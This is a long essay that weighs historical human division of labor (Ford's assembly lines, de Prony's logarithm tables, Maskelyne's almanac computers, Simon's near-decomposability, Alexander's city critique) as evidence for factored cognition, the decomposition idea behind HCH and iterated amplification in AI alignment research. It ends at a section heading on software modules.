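# Human division of labor in science and organizations as evidence about factored cognition

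## What factored cognition claims and what organizations can show

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many workers can solve a hard problem by each doing a small, mostly independent piece of the reasoning, without any of them seeing the whole. The name comes from research on artificial intelligence, where the workers would be copies of a language model. Dividing work among people who each know only a part is much older, and firms, government departments, laboratories and markets all depend on it. Their record is the largest body of evidence on the hypothesis, but it is easy to misread, because an organization can solve a problem that no member understands and still rely on members who understand a great deal.

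### Ought's thought experiment

The usual starting point is *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that looked for ways to use machine learning for deliberation. It describes a person who has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. The person could answer many questions this way, but probably not one from an unfamiliar field of physics, because 15 minutes is too short to learn the field. In what Ought calls a one-step amplification, the person can hand up to 100 tasks to assistants. These are copies of the person with the same ability, motivation and 15-minute limit, but they run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants, and so on. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, would remain out of reach.

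If every worker delegates b tasks and there are d levels below the top, the number of workers is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

With b = 100 it rises steeply:

| Levels below the top | Workers | Total work at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 101 | about 25 hours |
| 2 | 10,101 | about 2,500 hours |
| 3 | 1,010,101 | about 250,000 hours |

Three levels already come to some 126 working years of 2,000 hours. These totals are upper limits, because a worker who divides fifteen minutes among 100 tasks has nine seconds to write each question and read its answer, and no time to think about how the answers fit together. A worker who gives each task a minute can delegate only 15, and three levels then hold 3,616 workers instead of a million. The short working time therefore limits the width of the tree as well as what each person can think through.

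### Bounded context and HCH

The limit on Ought's workers is an example of bounded context, which is a limit on how much of the problem, and of earlier work on it, one worker can see. Workers still have the knowledge they started with, so an assistant who can do algebra can use it on the task. But the assistant doesn't see the reasoning that led to the question or what the other 99 are finding out. The whole arrangement is a decomposition tree, in which a worker splits a question, passes the parts to other workers, and combines their answers.

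In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealized tree of consultations with no limit on its depth. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best available way to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgment.

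If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the machine achieves nothing. As the commenter Vaniver pointed out below the post, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. Vaniver suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can and split only the questions that are too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that it would follow from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each one separately. The copy working on the first lemma might split it again. At some level, copies write down proofs and pass them back up. Since the branches do not communicate, copies might prove the same lemma thousands of times. paulfchristiano also conceded that when chains of questions may never end, more than one pattern of answers satisfies the definition, and ruling out the bad ones takes extra work.

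Another commenter, cousin_it, asked for the hardest problem that a finite version could solve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day per person. By the formula above, that is about 1.1 billion days of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could pass along pointers, references to material too long to copy into a question. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether a billion single days can replace the years that one student spends, which can't be settled by counting workers.

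Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a practical reason to hope that factored cognition works. A person who cannot judge a long answer to a hard question can often judge or demonstrate one small step towards it. Ought planned to record people deliberating in explicit actions with narrow context, so that a model could learn to imitate them and researchers could then apply the model repeatedly. This is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Christiano's approach to alignment. Ought's 2022 primer, *Factored Cognition*, emphasizes supervision more. If a system follows a task decomposition that people understand, they can supervise its reasoning, whereas with end-to-end training they can supervise only the final results.

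### Two claims that organizations support unequally

Arguments from organizations to factored cognition often conflate the claim that no member understands the whole with the claim that no member needs more than a small piece of context. If everyone working on a large problem has only a small piece of context, nobody understands the whole, but people who do not understand the whole may still need extensive context. Suppose ten specialists each spend twenty years on a tenth of a subject. None of them understands all of it, yet a newcomer with 15 minutes could not replace any of them. Most organizations are like this to some degree. They show that no member understands the whole but leave open whether small pieces of context would be enough.

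A car factory comes about as close as anything to supporting both claims. Henry Ford's memoir *My Life and Work*, written with Samuel Crowther and published in 1922, is a boastful account of his own plants, but its figures are specific. Of all the jobs, 43 percent took no more than a day of training and another 36 percent no more than a week. Only 1 percent, such as tool making and die sinking, took more than a year. On the chassis line, one man inserted a bolt, another put on its nut and a third tightened it. Steel hardeners had once judged the heat of the furnace by experience, but under the new system the man at the furnace never saw the temperature gauge and followed coloured lights instead. Ford thought it unnecessary for any department to know what another was doing.

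Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987), in *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, studied development projects at twenty car companies in Japan, Europe and the United States. In their model, a project consists of concept generation, product planning, product engineering and production engineering, each of which is divided into tasks, subtasks and sub-subtasks until no one divides them further. This forms a decomposition tree, but the tasks at the bottom include coordination as well as engineering, and the coordination tasks exist only because the work is divided. A project that buys a part from a supplier or reuses an old one saves engineering hours, but may lose some of that saving to extra coordination.

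The more successful projects also did not divide the work very finely. According to *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that looks back on this research, Japanese projects had on average half as many long-term participants as American and European ones, so each engineer had a wider task. The best firms also used "heavyweight" project management, which put a powerful manager in charge of the product, and they excelled in time, cost and quality. This comparison is only suggestive, because the Japanese firms also overlapped successive stages of work and managed their suppliers differently. As Clark and colleagues point out, a project's own hours exclude engineering done by suppliers, so a smaller team may partly mean that more of the work happened elsewhere. Still, an engineer on such a project can need to understand much more than a fragment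 of the car, though not all of it.

### Four questions to put to a case

The factory and the design team differ in several ways at once, and it helps to ask the same things of every case of divided work:

1. How much did each worker have to know?
2. Who designed the division of work, and at what cost?
3. How did anyone check the parts?
4. Did anyone hold the overview, meaning enough understanding of the whole to see whether the division was right and the parts combined?

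Training time roughly measures how much a worker had to know, but it leaves out the knowledge that accumulates on the job. Clark and colleagues note that a car design lasts for years while the organization that develops cars may last for decades, and that its engineering know-how and procedures outlive any one design. An engineer with a narrow assignment may draw on all of that, whereas a worker in Ought's tree gets a question and 15 minutes.

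The work of designing a division of labour can be hard to see once the division is in place. At Ford, for example, one man had assembled a flywheel magneto in about 20 minutes. In 1913 the company split the job into 29 operations, which cut the labour time to 13 minutes 10 seconds. Raising the line by eight inches cut it to seven minutes, and experiments with the line's speed cut it to five. More than half of the saving therefore came after the split, from people who could watch the whole line and adjust it. *My Life and Work* also gives an earlier output of 35 to 40 magnetos per man in a nine-hour day, or roughly 14 or 15 minutes each. Measured from that starting time instead of 20 minutes, the share is larger still. Ford argued that he had moved skill into planning, management and tool building rather than removing it, and that unskilled men could enjoy the results. By his account, jobs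 that anyone could learn in a day relied on the work of a few people whose skills took years to learn.

The same caution applies to AI systems. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that use more computation when a language model answers, distinguishes systems in which people alone design the subtasks from those in which a model helps. Subtasks designed by people alone suit known processes that may have taken years of experience to work out, such as designing, coding, reviewing and testing software, but the list of subtasks cannot change to suit an unusual input. If such a system succeeds, it shows that the model can carry out a good division of the work, but not whether the model could have found one itself.

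A part is easy to check when it can be judged right or wrong by itself. Ford's men at first assembled pistons and rods with no inspection, and many of the assemblies came back from the motor line as defective. The foreman who later split the job into three also put an inspector at the end of the bench, who needed to know very little about the rest of the car. To check a car design, however, engineers have to build prototypes and test them in laboratories or on proving grounds, then make new drawings if the results are poor. Each prototype tests many decisions together, so a failure may not show whose decision was at fault.

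Ford gave the overview to the people who planned the entire work and had to see that the departments worked towards the same end. In the best design projects, the heavyweight manager had at least a large share of it. A case is much weaker evidence for factored cognition if someone with such an overview was repairing the division of labour throughout, because even the person at the top of Ought's tree has only 15 minutes.

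### What one case can prove

A single success, such as Ford's magneto assembly line, proves that some problems can be divided, which nobody disputes. A general method requires much more, because workers must keep dividing the subproblems until every piece fits within one worker's context. Suppose that each subproblem divides cleanly with probability p, independently of the others, and that the answer requires all n of them. The whole then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is 37 percent for 100 subproblems and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000.

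That model is too pessimistic in some ways. A worker who gets stuck can say so, as Vaniver suggested Hugh might do, and the worker above can try a different split. Some subproblems have substitutes, and several workers can attempt the same one. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that somebody notices every bad division. It may be worse when every worker answers correctly but the questions together leave out something that mattered, because no check on the separate parts would catch the omission.

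Organizations are also a selected sample. Firms hire more people where the work can be divided, and work that one mind has to hold together tends to stay with one person or a small team, so a survey of large organizations will mostly find problems that divide. Failures need equal care, because a better division may exist even when one division fails under one set of rules. This applies both to the clumsiness of real bureaucracies, which critics of HCH cite, and to Ought's trials of relay programming on coding puzzles.

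Whether the problem was new also matters. By the time of Ford's memoir, the company had reached around four thousand cars a day, and someone had already worked out the parts of each car and the order in which to assemble them. A case is better evidence about factored cognition when nobody had worked out such a plan beforehand, and when the people who divided the problem saw no more of it than the people who worked on the parts.

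## Human computers and the making of mathematical tables

Until electronic machines took over the work, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Many computers made tables of logarithms, sines or positions of the Moon, so that navigators, surveyors and astronomers could look a number up instead of working it out. In the most finely divided projects, someone could fill a page with correct logarithms without knowing what a logarithm is. This may be the closest human work comes to the small, self-contained tasks in Ought's tree.

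### De Prony's logarithm factory

In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for new trigonometric tables, because the metric reform had replaced the right angle's 90 degrees with a decimal division. The government also wanted the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000, twice the range of the largest known tables. In an 1824 lecture, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled that he could not hope to live long enough to finish using the existing methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the chapter on the division of labour, and decided to manufacture logarithms the way one manufactures pins.

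De Prony formed three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into numbers and wrote the top line of each sheet. A third group, which he put at 70 or 80 people, filled in the lines below. Its members only had to add, subtract and write legibly, and each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. By de Prony's count, at most 1 percent of the 2.3 million numbers came from formulas, and the third group produced the rest.

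Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, accepts this outline but not the headcount. He concludes from payrolls and signed sheets that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 computers at a time. A staff list from late 1795 has five mathematicians working on the tables alongside 18 computers and verifiers, so planning took a larger share of the staff than de Prony's figures imply. Several people who signed sheets are listed there as geographers, so they were less like novices than the story suggests. Roegel also notes that Smith's pin makers each performed a different operation, whereas de Prony's computers nearly all did the same thing on different stretches of the table.

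### The method of differences

The third group needed so little knowledge because it used the method of differences. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a machine to do the same work, and in an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy he described a trial in which it tabulated x² + x + 41. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 the values are 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The gaps between them, called first differences, are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the gaps between those, called second differences, are always 2. A worker who starts with 41, 2 and 2 can therefore continue the table indefinitely by addition. The next value is 41 + 2 = 43, and the next first difference is 2 + 2 = 4, so the value after that is 43 + 4 = 47.

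Any polynomial of degree n has a constant nth difference. A logarithm is not a polynomial, but over a short stretch its higher differences change so slowly that the computers could treat the last one as constant. For most of the main table, the second group supplied a logarithm and its first six differences at every 200th number. The first difference, for example, came from the series

log(n + 1) − log n = M(1/n − 1/(2n²) + 1/(3n³) − …), with M ≈ 0.4343.

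Calculating 190,000 logarithms took only 950 such starting lines. After each starting line, everything a computer needed from earlier work was in the line above, and he didn't need to know who had written that line or why. The state of a long calculation fitted into about seven numbers, so bounded context barely hindered the workers.

### What one wrong addition does

Suppose that a computer tabulating x² + x + 41 reaches x = 3, adds 6 and 2 to get the new first difference, and writes 9 instead of 8. Every later addition is correct.

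| x | Correct value | Correct first difference | Value written | First difference written | Error in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 47 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 53 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 62 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 73 | 13 | 2 |
| 6 | 83 | 14 | 86 | 15 | 3 |
| 7 | 97 | 16 | 101 | 17 | 4 |

The error grows by one with each line. On a sheet of 100 lines, the last value is 10,037 instead of 9,941. A supervisor who picked one of the later lines and repeated its additions would find nothing wrong. But the second group had separately calculated the first value of the next stretch, which should agree with the end of this one. Babbage argued that if the last number on a page from his machine matched a number calculated beforehand, the whole page must be correct. For human computers this claim is slightly too strong, because two mistakes can cancel.

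A checker can also find the mistake, without knowing the formula, by taking differences of the finished column. The second differences of the faulty values are 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, and the 3 marks the bad addition.

A mistake by the second group is harder to see. If the starting second difference is 3 instead of 2, the error at x is x(x − 1)/2, which reaches 4,851 at the bottom of the sheet, yet the second differences still form a regular row of 3s. Only someone with an independent value for a later line could detect the mistake. By Roegel's formula, an error in the starting second difference grows 19,900-fold over 200 lines, and one in the sixth difference grows more than 82 billion-fold. The second group therefore had to carry the sixth difference to as many as 25 decimal places for logarithms that had 14.

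### Two computers and the same mistake

Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had been using duplicate computation for decades by then. His *Nautical Almanac*, first published in 1767, gave the Moon's predicted distance from certain stars every three hours so that sailors could find their longitude. One wrong digit could put a ship 60 miles out. Mary Croarken describes his precautions in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007). Maskelyne gave each month to two computers, who worked at home by his written rules and posted their tables back to him. He passed the tables to a third person, the comparer. For the Moon's position, one computer calculated every noon and the other every midnight. The comparer merged the two series and took six orders of differences, so that a slip by either computer would break the pattern. The comparer also recalculated some typical values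 in case both computers had made the same mistake.

In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchens noticed that the tables from Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins were too similar. The two men lived in London, went to the same coffee house, and had been copying from each other. Maskelyne dismissed both and demanded payment for the extra work they had caused. Afterwards he tried to pair computers who lived far apart.

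Keeping computers apart prevents them from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistakes for other reasons. Babbage told Davy of a friend who had corrected more than 500 errors in the French Board of Longitude's tables of the Sun and Moon. He wrote that such errors were especially dangerous because independent computers using the same tables "will agree in the same errors." Roegel quotes a stronger claim by the science writer Dionysius Lardner, who reported in 1834 that de Prony had often seen three or more computers, working separately, return the same wrong number.

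As a rough calculation, suppose that each of two computers gets one number in a thousand wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both go wrong on the same number about once in a million, and even then they will often write different digits. But suppose that one mistake in ten has a cause that affects both of them in the same way, such as a misprint in a reference table. Then about one number in 10,000 passes the comparison with an error. In a table of 2.3 million numbers, that is about 230 undetected errors instead of two or three. A third computer who uses the same reference table wouldn't catch these. The assistants in Ought's tree are copies of one person, so they would have even more causes of error in common.

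De Prony's tables survive in two manuscript sets, one from each round of calculation, and they show another way duplication can fail. Apart from the first 10,000 logarithms, Roegel found the sets nearly identical, including their errors and oddities. He doubts that so many shared oddities arose independently, and thinks that when two sheets disagreed, somebody redid one until they matched. This ensured that the sheets agreed, but not that they were correct. Nobody seems to have finished comparing the first 10,000 logarithms. In a sample of 120, the last digits differ between the sets in 114 cases, where most of the values in one set are right and almost all in the other are wrong. A comparison would have revealed the discrepancies, but somebody would still have had to work out which set to trust.

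### The Mathematical Tables Project

In 1938, the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency that gave work to the unemployed, started a much larger computing group in New York, the Mathematical Tables Project, which used unskilled workers. Most earlier computing groups had relied on well-educated assistants who could work independently, according to *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* (Grier, 1998). Many of Maskelyne's computers, for example, were schoolmasters or clergymen, and each did the whole calculation for an entry, which could take 12 look-ups and 14 arithmetical operations.

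The Mathematical Tables Project had about 450 staff at its peak, according to *Prehistory*, a history page from NIST, the American standards agency. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics but could not find work as a mathematician, led the Planning Committee, which broke each calculation into steps and prepared worksheets. Most computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two people divided. Since many workers did not understand negative numbers, they used black and red pencils. A sign on the wall read that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. If a sum mixed the colours, they had to hand the sheet to Group 2. Workers therefore had to recognize which sums to pass on, but did not have to know why those sums were different.

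During the war the project also did calculations for the Manhattan Project without telling its computers the purpose of the work. Richard Feynman recalled, however, that the computing group at Los Alamos worked much better once its members knew the purpose of theirs.

The checks were unusually thorough. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes the checks on one four-volume table. The staff calculated the logarithms to 20 places, tested them by differencing, rounded them to 16 places and tested them again. Two of the volumes covered whole numbers up to 99,999, and the other two covered the same numbers divided by 10,000. Each logarithm in the first pair should therefore exceed the corresponding one in the second by 4 ln 10. The staff added the entries in groups of ten and confirmed that the corresponding sums differed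 by 40 ln 10.

That comparison could not expose an error that both pairs of volumes had inherited from the same worksheet. The staff had a better test in the base-10 logarithms that the British table-maker Thompson was publishing. For the numbers from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 30,000 to 100,000, they converted sums of his values, compared them with their own, and found no error in either table. Because Thompson's table was separate work, this is much stronger evidence of accuracy than the project's general reputation. The size of the staff does not show how much labour the method required, because the project existed to keep people employed and most of them worked with pencil and paper although desk calculators were already common.

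### What the planners knew and the computers did not

Computers using the New York worksheets had to know hardly anything. It is less clear how much de Prony's computers had to know, because even subtraction left some decisions open. Each higher difference had more decimal places than the one before it, so somebody had to decide when to round. Roegel reconstructed two main rules from the manuscripts. For the logarithm of 10,200, whose last four digits should be 6192, one rule gives 6204 and the other 6186. De Prony seems to have realized too late how much he had left unspecified, and Roegel thinks that members of the second or third group sometimes chose a better procedure on their own initiative. This is one reason for some caution about de Prony's remark that the least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. He also gave no figures for it and was recalling events of thirty years earlier.

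Designing the work required far more knowledge than carrying it out, and much of that knowledge predated both projects. Henry Briggs had used an equivalent form of interpolation in 1624. De Prony built on a general formula for differences that Joseph-Louis Lagrange had published in 1772. Blanch's table of natural logarithms started from one that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, had spent six years calculating in the eighteenth century. Her staff found errors in 13 of his entries, most of them probably misprints.

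The computers did not need an overview because the planners had one, at least of the mathematics. Checking the calculations could not settle whether anyone should make the tables. De Prony's tables were never printed. Britain offered in 1819 to share the cost of printing them, but Roegel thinks the plan probably failed mainly because the tables used the decimal division of the angle, which the British did not use.

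In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, Babbage used de Prony's workshop to argue that dividing mental work saves money, because an employer can buy exactly the amount of skill each process needs. He had already estimated, in his letter to Davy, that his engine would reduce de Prony's staff from 96 to 12, mostly by replacing the third group. One or two people could also do the work of the first group, because its formulas were already published.

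The tables are strong evidence that people with almost no context can carry out a long calculation once someone has found a method for dividing it. They provide little evidence about whether such people could have found the method. De Prony's computers could rely on the line above because the mathematicians had shown that it contained everything relevant. Someone still looking for a formula does not know which earlier results will matter, and so cannot reduce them to seven numbers for the next person.

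## Near-decomposability: when a system can be split into parts

De Prony's computers could work separately because each needed little from the others. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems usually consist of parts within parts, and that over short periods each part is similarly unaffected by most of what happens in the others. If hard problems also have this structure, many workers with bounded context should be able to divide them up.

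### The two watchmakers

In Simon's parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch therefore takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and a phone call destroys only the assembly he is working on.

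Suppose that the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 each time either man adds a piece. Simon compared them by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora must complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes, which gives a factor of 1/111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, a factor of 20.
- Tempus finishes only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, about 44 in a million, while Hora finishes 0.99¹⁰, or nine in ten. This is a factor of about 20,000.

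The product is about 3,600, and Simon concluded that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch.

That is roughly twice the true figure, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains to students of computer systems at MIT. Let Sₙ be the expected number of additions needed to finish an assembly of n pieces. The watchmaker must first get n − 1 pieces together and then add one more, which succeeds with probability 1 − p. If it fails, he starts again. So Sₙ = (Sₙ₋₁ + 1)/(1 − p), and since S₀ = 0,

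Sₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

For Tempus this comes to 2,316,257 additions. Hora needs about 10.57 for each assembly and about 1,174 for the whole watch, so Tempus needs about 1,973 times as many.

Simon's mistake was in the second factor. He multiplied the loss per interruption by the number of attempts, but most of Hora's attempts are uninterrupted and use all ten additions. Hora's average attempt therefore takes about 9.6 additions instead of 5, and the factor should be about 10.5.

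The size of Hora's advantage depends heavily on the phone:

| Chance of interruption per piece | Additions by Tempus | Additions by Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |

With no interruptions, Hora is slower than Tempus because he has to join his subassemblies as well as build them. Tempus stays ahead until interruptions reach about one in 5,000 additions. The count also leaves out the work of designing a watch whose subassemblies hold together. Simon warned against taking the number seriously. He mainly wanted to explain why complex forms could evolve at all, and argued that they evolve from simple elements much faster if there are stable intermediate forms.

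### Strong links inside, weak links between

A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. In the illustrative matrix below, each entry shows how fast one cubicle warms, in degrees per hour, for each degree by which the other is hotter.

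| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large entries lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. A matrix is nearly decomposable if someone can order its rows and columns so that every entry outside such blocks is at most some small number ε. How small ε must be depends on how good an approximation the user wants. With these coefficients, the temperatures develop as follows:

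| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 hours | 24.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 3 days | 21.2 | 21.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 10 days | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Simon's first proposition is that in the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others. Within three hours each room has settled close to its own average, with little influence from the other room. His second is that in the long run each part depends on the others only in aggregate. If both cubicles in room B had started at 15 degrees instead of 18 and 12, every reading in room A would have changed by less than a hundredth of a degree. Someone forecasting room A therefore needs to know only the average temperature of room B.

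But the forecaster does need that number. Anyone who ignored room B would keep predicting 25 degrees for room A, which is nearly right after three hours but five degrees wrong after ten days. Workers who never exchange results can make the same mistake, even if each understands their own part perfectly.

The general result behind the two propositions is the Simon–Ando theorem. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable per subsystem. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) gives a later proof for matrices of probabilities. For example, if a person wanders at random through the building, moving often between cubicles but seldom between rooms, her likely position soon depends on the room where she started but no longer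 on the cubicle. Much later, it does not depend on the room either. The theorem takes the grouping into rooms as given, so it does not help anyone find that grouping.

### The safe with ten dials

Simon extended the argument to problem solving, where a partial result that someone can recognize as progress acts as a stable subassembly. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. The safe has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations, and a thief who can test only the whole combination must try about half of them on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 trials per dial, or 500 altogether.

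Without the clicks, each dial would still have one correct setting regardless of the others, but ten thieves with a dial each would gain nothing because none of them could tell when to stop. Dividing a problem therefore requires both independent parts and a signal that a part is correct. In de Prony's workshop, the separately calculated value at the start of the next stretch gave such a signal.

An imperfect signal can still help, but the possibilities it leaves open on each dial multiply. If every dial also clicks at one wrong setting, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain to be tested. With nine false clicks per dial, ten billion remain. And if the right setting of one dial depends on another, as in the problems that Luigi Marengo and Giovanni Dosi later modelled, a click may give little information until both are right.

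Sometimes a designer can arrange a system so that its parts can be checked separately. Every computer on the Internet needs a unique name, and Saltzer points out that no central office could choose hundreds of millions of them. Instead, a central authority assigns the ending "edu", whoever manages "edu" assigns "mit" within it, and so on down to a single group. A person naming a new machine only has to avoid the names already used in that group for the full name to be unique across the whole network.

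### Are most complex systems like this?

Simon conceded that near-decomposability is a strong property that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have. He thought it was common in practice because hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. In *The Architect of Complexity*, Levin judges that the similarities Simon found between physical, biological and social systems go well beyond metaphor. But exceptions are easy to find. Saltzer lists the weather, the World Wide Web and the network of who knows whom, and adds that meteorologists model the weather hierarchically only because this makes the calculations tractable. The blog post *Complex systems* argues that Simon's reasoning suits things shaped by design or natural selection, and that much of a city was shaped by neither. A labour union, for example, influences the state without being part of it.

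Simon recognized that such examples might be hard to notice. If important systems are complex without being hierarchic, he wrote, "they may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding." He did not try to settle how far people understand the world because it is hierarchic, and how far it only looks hierarchic because they miss the systems that are not.

Simon's evidence from organizations is weaker than it looks. He compared departmental boundaries to the walls of the building because each employee deals with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates. But having few contacts does not put people into separate groups. A long chain in which everyone talks only to two neighbours has no natural departments.

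Simon also said that the flows of materials between industries in an economy form a nearly decomposable matrix, except that consumption has strong links to almost everything. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, applied the idea to 139 industries in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Real matrices often lack the neat blocks of Simon's example, so Yang sorted the links into five strengths, choosing the cut-offs by trial and error, and joined the industries with the strongest links first. In the resulting model, a 10 percent rise in farm prices affected only 18 industries, including farming. This is weak evidence that the economy has such parts, because joining the strongest links first produces nested groups in almost any connected network, and the price calculation assumed that increases spread through those groups.

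Christopher Alexander made the best-known objection in *A City is Not a Tree* (1965). He calls a collection of sets a tree if, for any two of them, either one contains the other or they share no elements. A semilattice also allows sets to overlap partially, as long as the overlap is itself in the collection. A tree on 20 elements can contain at most 19 sets of two or more elements, while a semilattice can contain over a million.

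Alexander, an architect, thought that planners designed cities as trees, in which separate parts never overlap, and that living cities were semilattices, in which they can. At one corner in Berkeley, people waiting for the traffic light read the papers on a newsrack in a drugstore entrance, so the newsrack belongs with the light and the pavement as well as with the drugstore. A plan for Middlesbrough in England divided the town into 29 neighbourhoods, but the areas served by its schools, clubs and post offices crossed the boundaries. In Chicago the mayor's organization chart was a tree, but actual influence shifted from week to week with each new problem.

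Alexander wrote that in a tree, pieces of different units connect only through the units as wholes. This is close to Simon's second proposition, but it does not allow for approximation. Simon expected some links between parts, so overlap alone does not refute him. The strength of those links matters, and Alexander did not measure it. A planner could probably ignore the newsrack, but not the hundreds of thousands of Londoners who lived in one community and worked in another.

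In *A city is not a semilattice either* (1976), the mathematician Frank Harary and the architect J. Rockey accepted Alexander's claim that a city is not a tree but rejected his alternative, the semilattice. By their definition, a semilattice needs a single lowest point above any two points, and even a simple grid of streets does not always have one. They also complained that his units kept changing, from traffic lights and people to whole neighbourhoods. Alexander admitted that he could not yet draw a city with the right overlaps, and that the wrong overlaps produce chaos. *A City Is a Complex Network* (2015) does call the city a tree, but only in the sense that it has far more small things than large ones. The same chapter holds that changing one element would affect virtually every other, so this kind of tree gives planners no separate pieces to work on.

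Overlap and hierarchy can also coexist. Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann (2009), in *Link communities reveal multi-scale complexity in networks*, note that a person may belong to a family, a workplace and a circle of friends, whereas the link between two people often exists for one main reason. They therefore grouped links instead of people, treating two links from the same person as similar if the people at the far ends had many neighbours in common. The links could then be arranged in a tree even where the people could not, because they belonged to several groups. On 11 networks, including phone calls, proteins and word associations, the groups matched independent information about the members better overall than groups from three standard methods. However, the same person or component can still be in several groups, so if work were divided this way, workers assigned to different groups would have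 to agree on how to treat that person or component.

### Dividing a problem before solving it

Anyone with enough thermometers can locate the walls of a finished building, but an unsolved problem offers nothing comparable to measure. Alexander had tried to overcome this difficulty in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, published the year before his essay. He listed 141 requirements for rebuilding an Indian village of 600 people, judged which ones interacted, and used a computer program to look for groups of requirements that a designer could handle separately.

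Gabriel (2023), in *Notes on "Notes on the Synthesis of Form"*, reconstructed the programs. About 1,400 links connected the requirements, so the average requirement interacted with about 20 others. Gabriel ran a new version of the first program 100 times on a group of 40 requirements and got 70 different divisions, all with the same score for the first split.

That program worked from the top down, and Alexander found a simple case in which this goes wrong. Suppose a requirement has three links to one small group on the left and one link to each of four small groups on the right. A program deciding only between left and right sends it right, because it has more links there in total. It then ends up in a group to which it has only one link, when it belonged with the group on the left. The worker who writes the first questions in a decomposition tree can make the same mistake, and it will remain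 unless workers further down can report the bad split and get the questions changed.

Even listing the links took a lot of knowledge. Alexander drew up the requirements while living in a village in India, and some of what he knew is missing from them. He justified central milking partly by saying that farmers who milked at home would adulterate the milk, which none of the 141 requirements mentions. In 1971 he rejected the idea of studying design methods apart from the practice of design. He now thought designers could find the independent pieces one at a time from their experience of buildings. His failure shows how much someone may need to know about a problem before looking for a good way to divide it, though it does not prove that the village had no good division.

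Saltzer distinguishes Simon's thesis that complex systems evolve towards hierarchy from advice to begin with one. The right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Simon said that signs of progress and previous experience of similar problems make a search selective. People often know from experience where to divide the work. Experience also helps people follow David Parnas's later advice to build software modules around the decisions most likely to change, since somebody has to foresee those changes. On a new problem, people may have little experience to use. A finished proof may consist of three lemmas that different people can check separately, but the person who chose those lemmas may have found them only after struggling with the whole theorem.

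## Modules and interfaces in software, from Parnas to open source

Programmers have to divide a program among themselves before it exists, so they face the same difficulty Alexander did with his village. They usually build it from modules, parts that someone can write or change with little knowledge of the others. A module's interface is what people working on other modules still need to know about it. Software is unusually good evidence about divided work because developers keep records of who changed what and when.

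### One program divided in two ways

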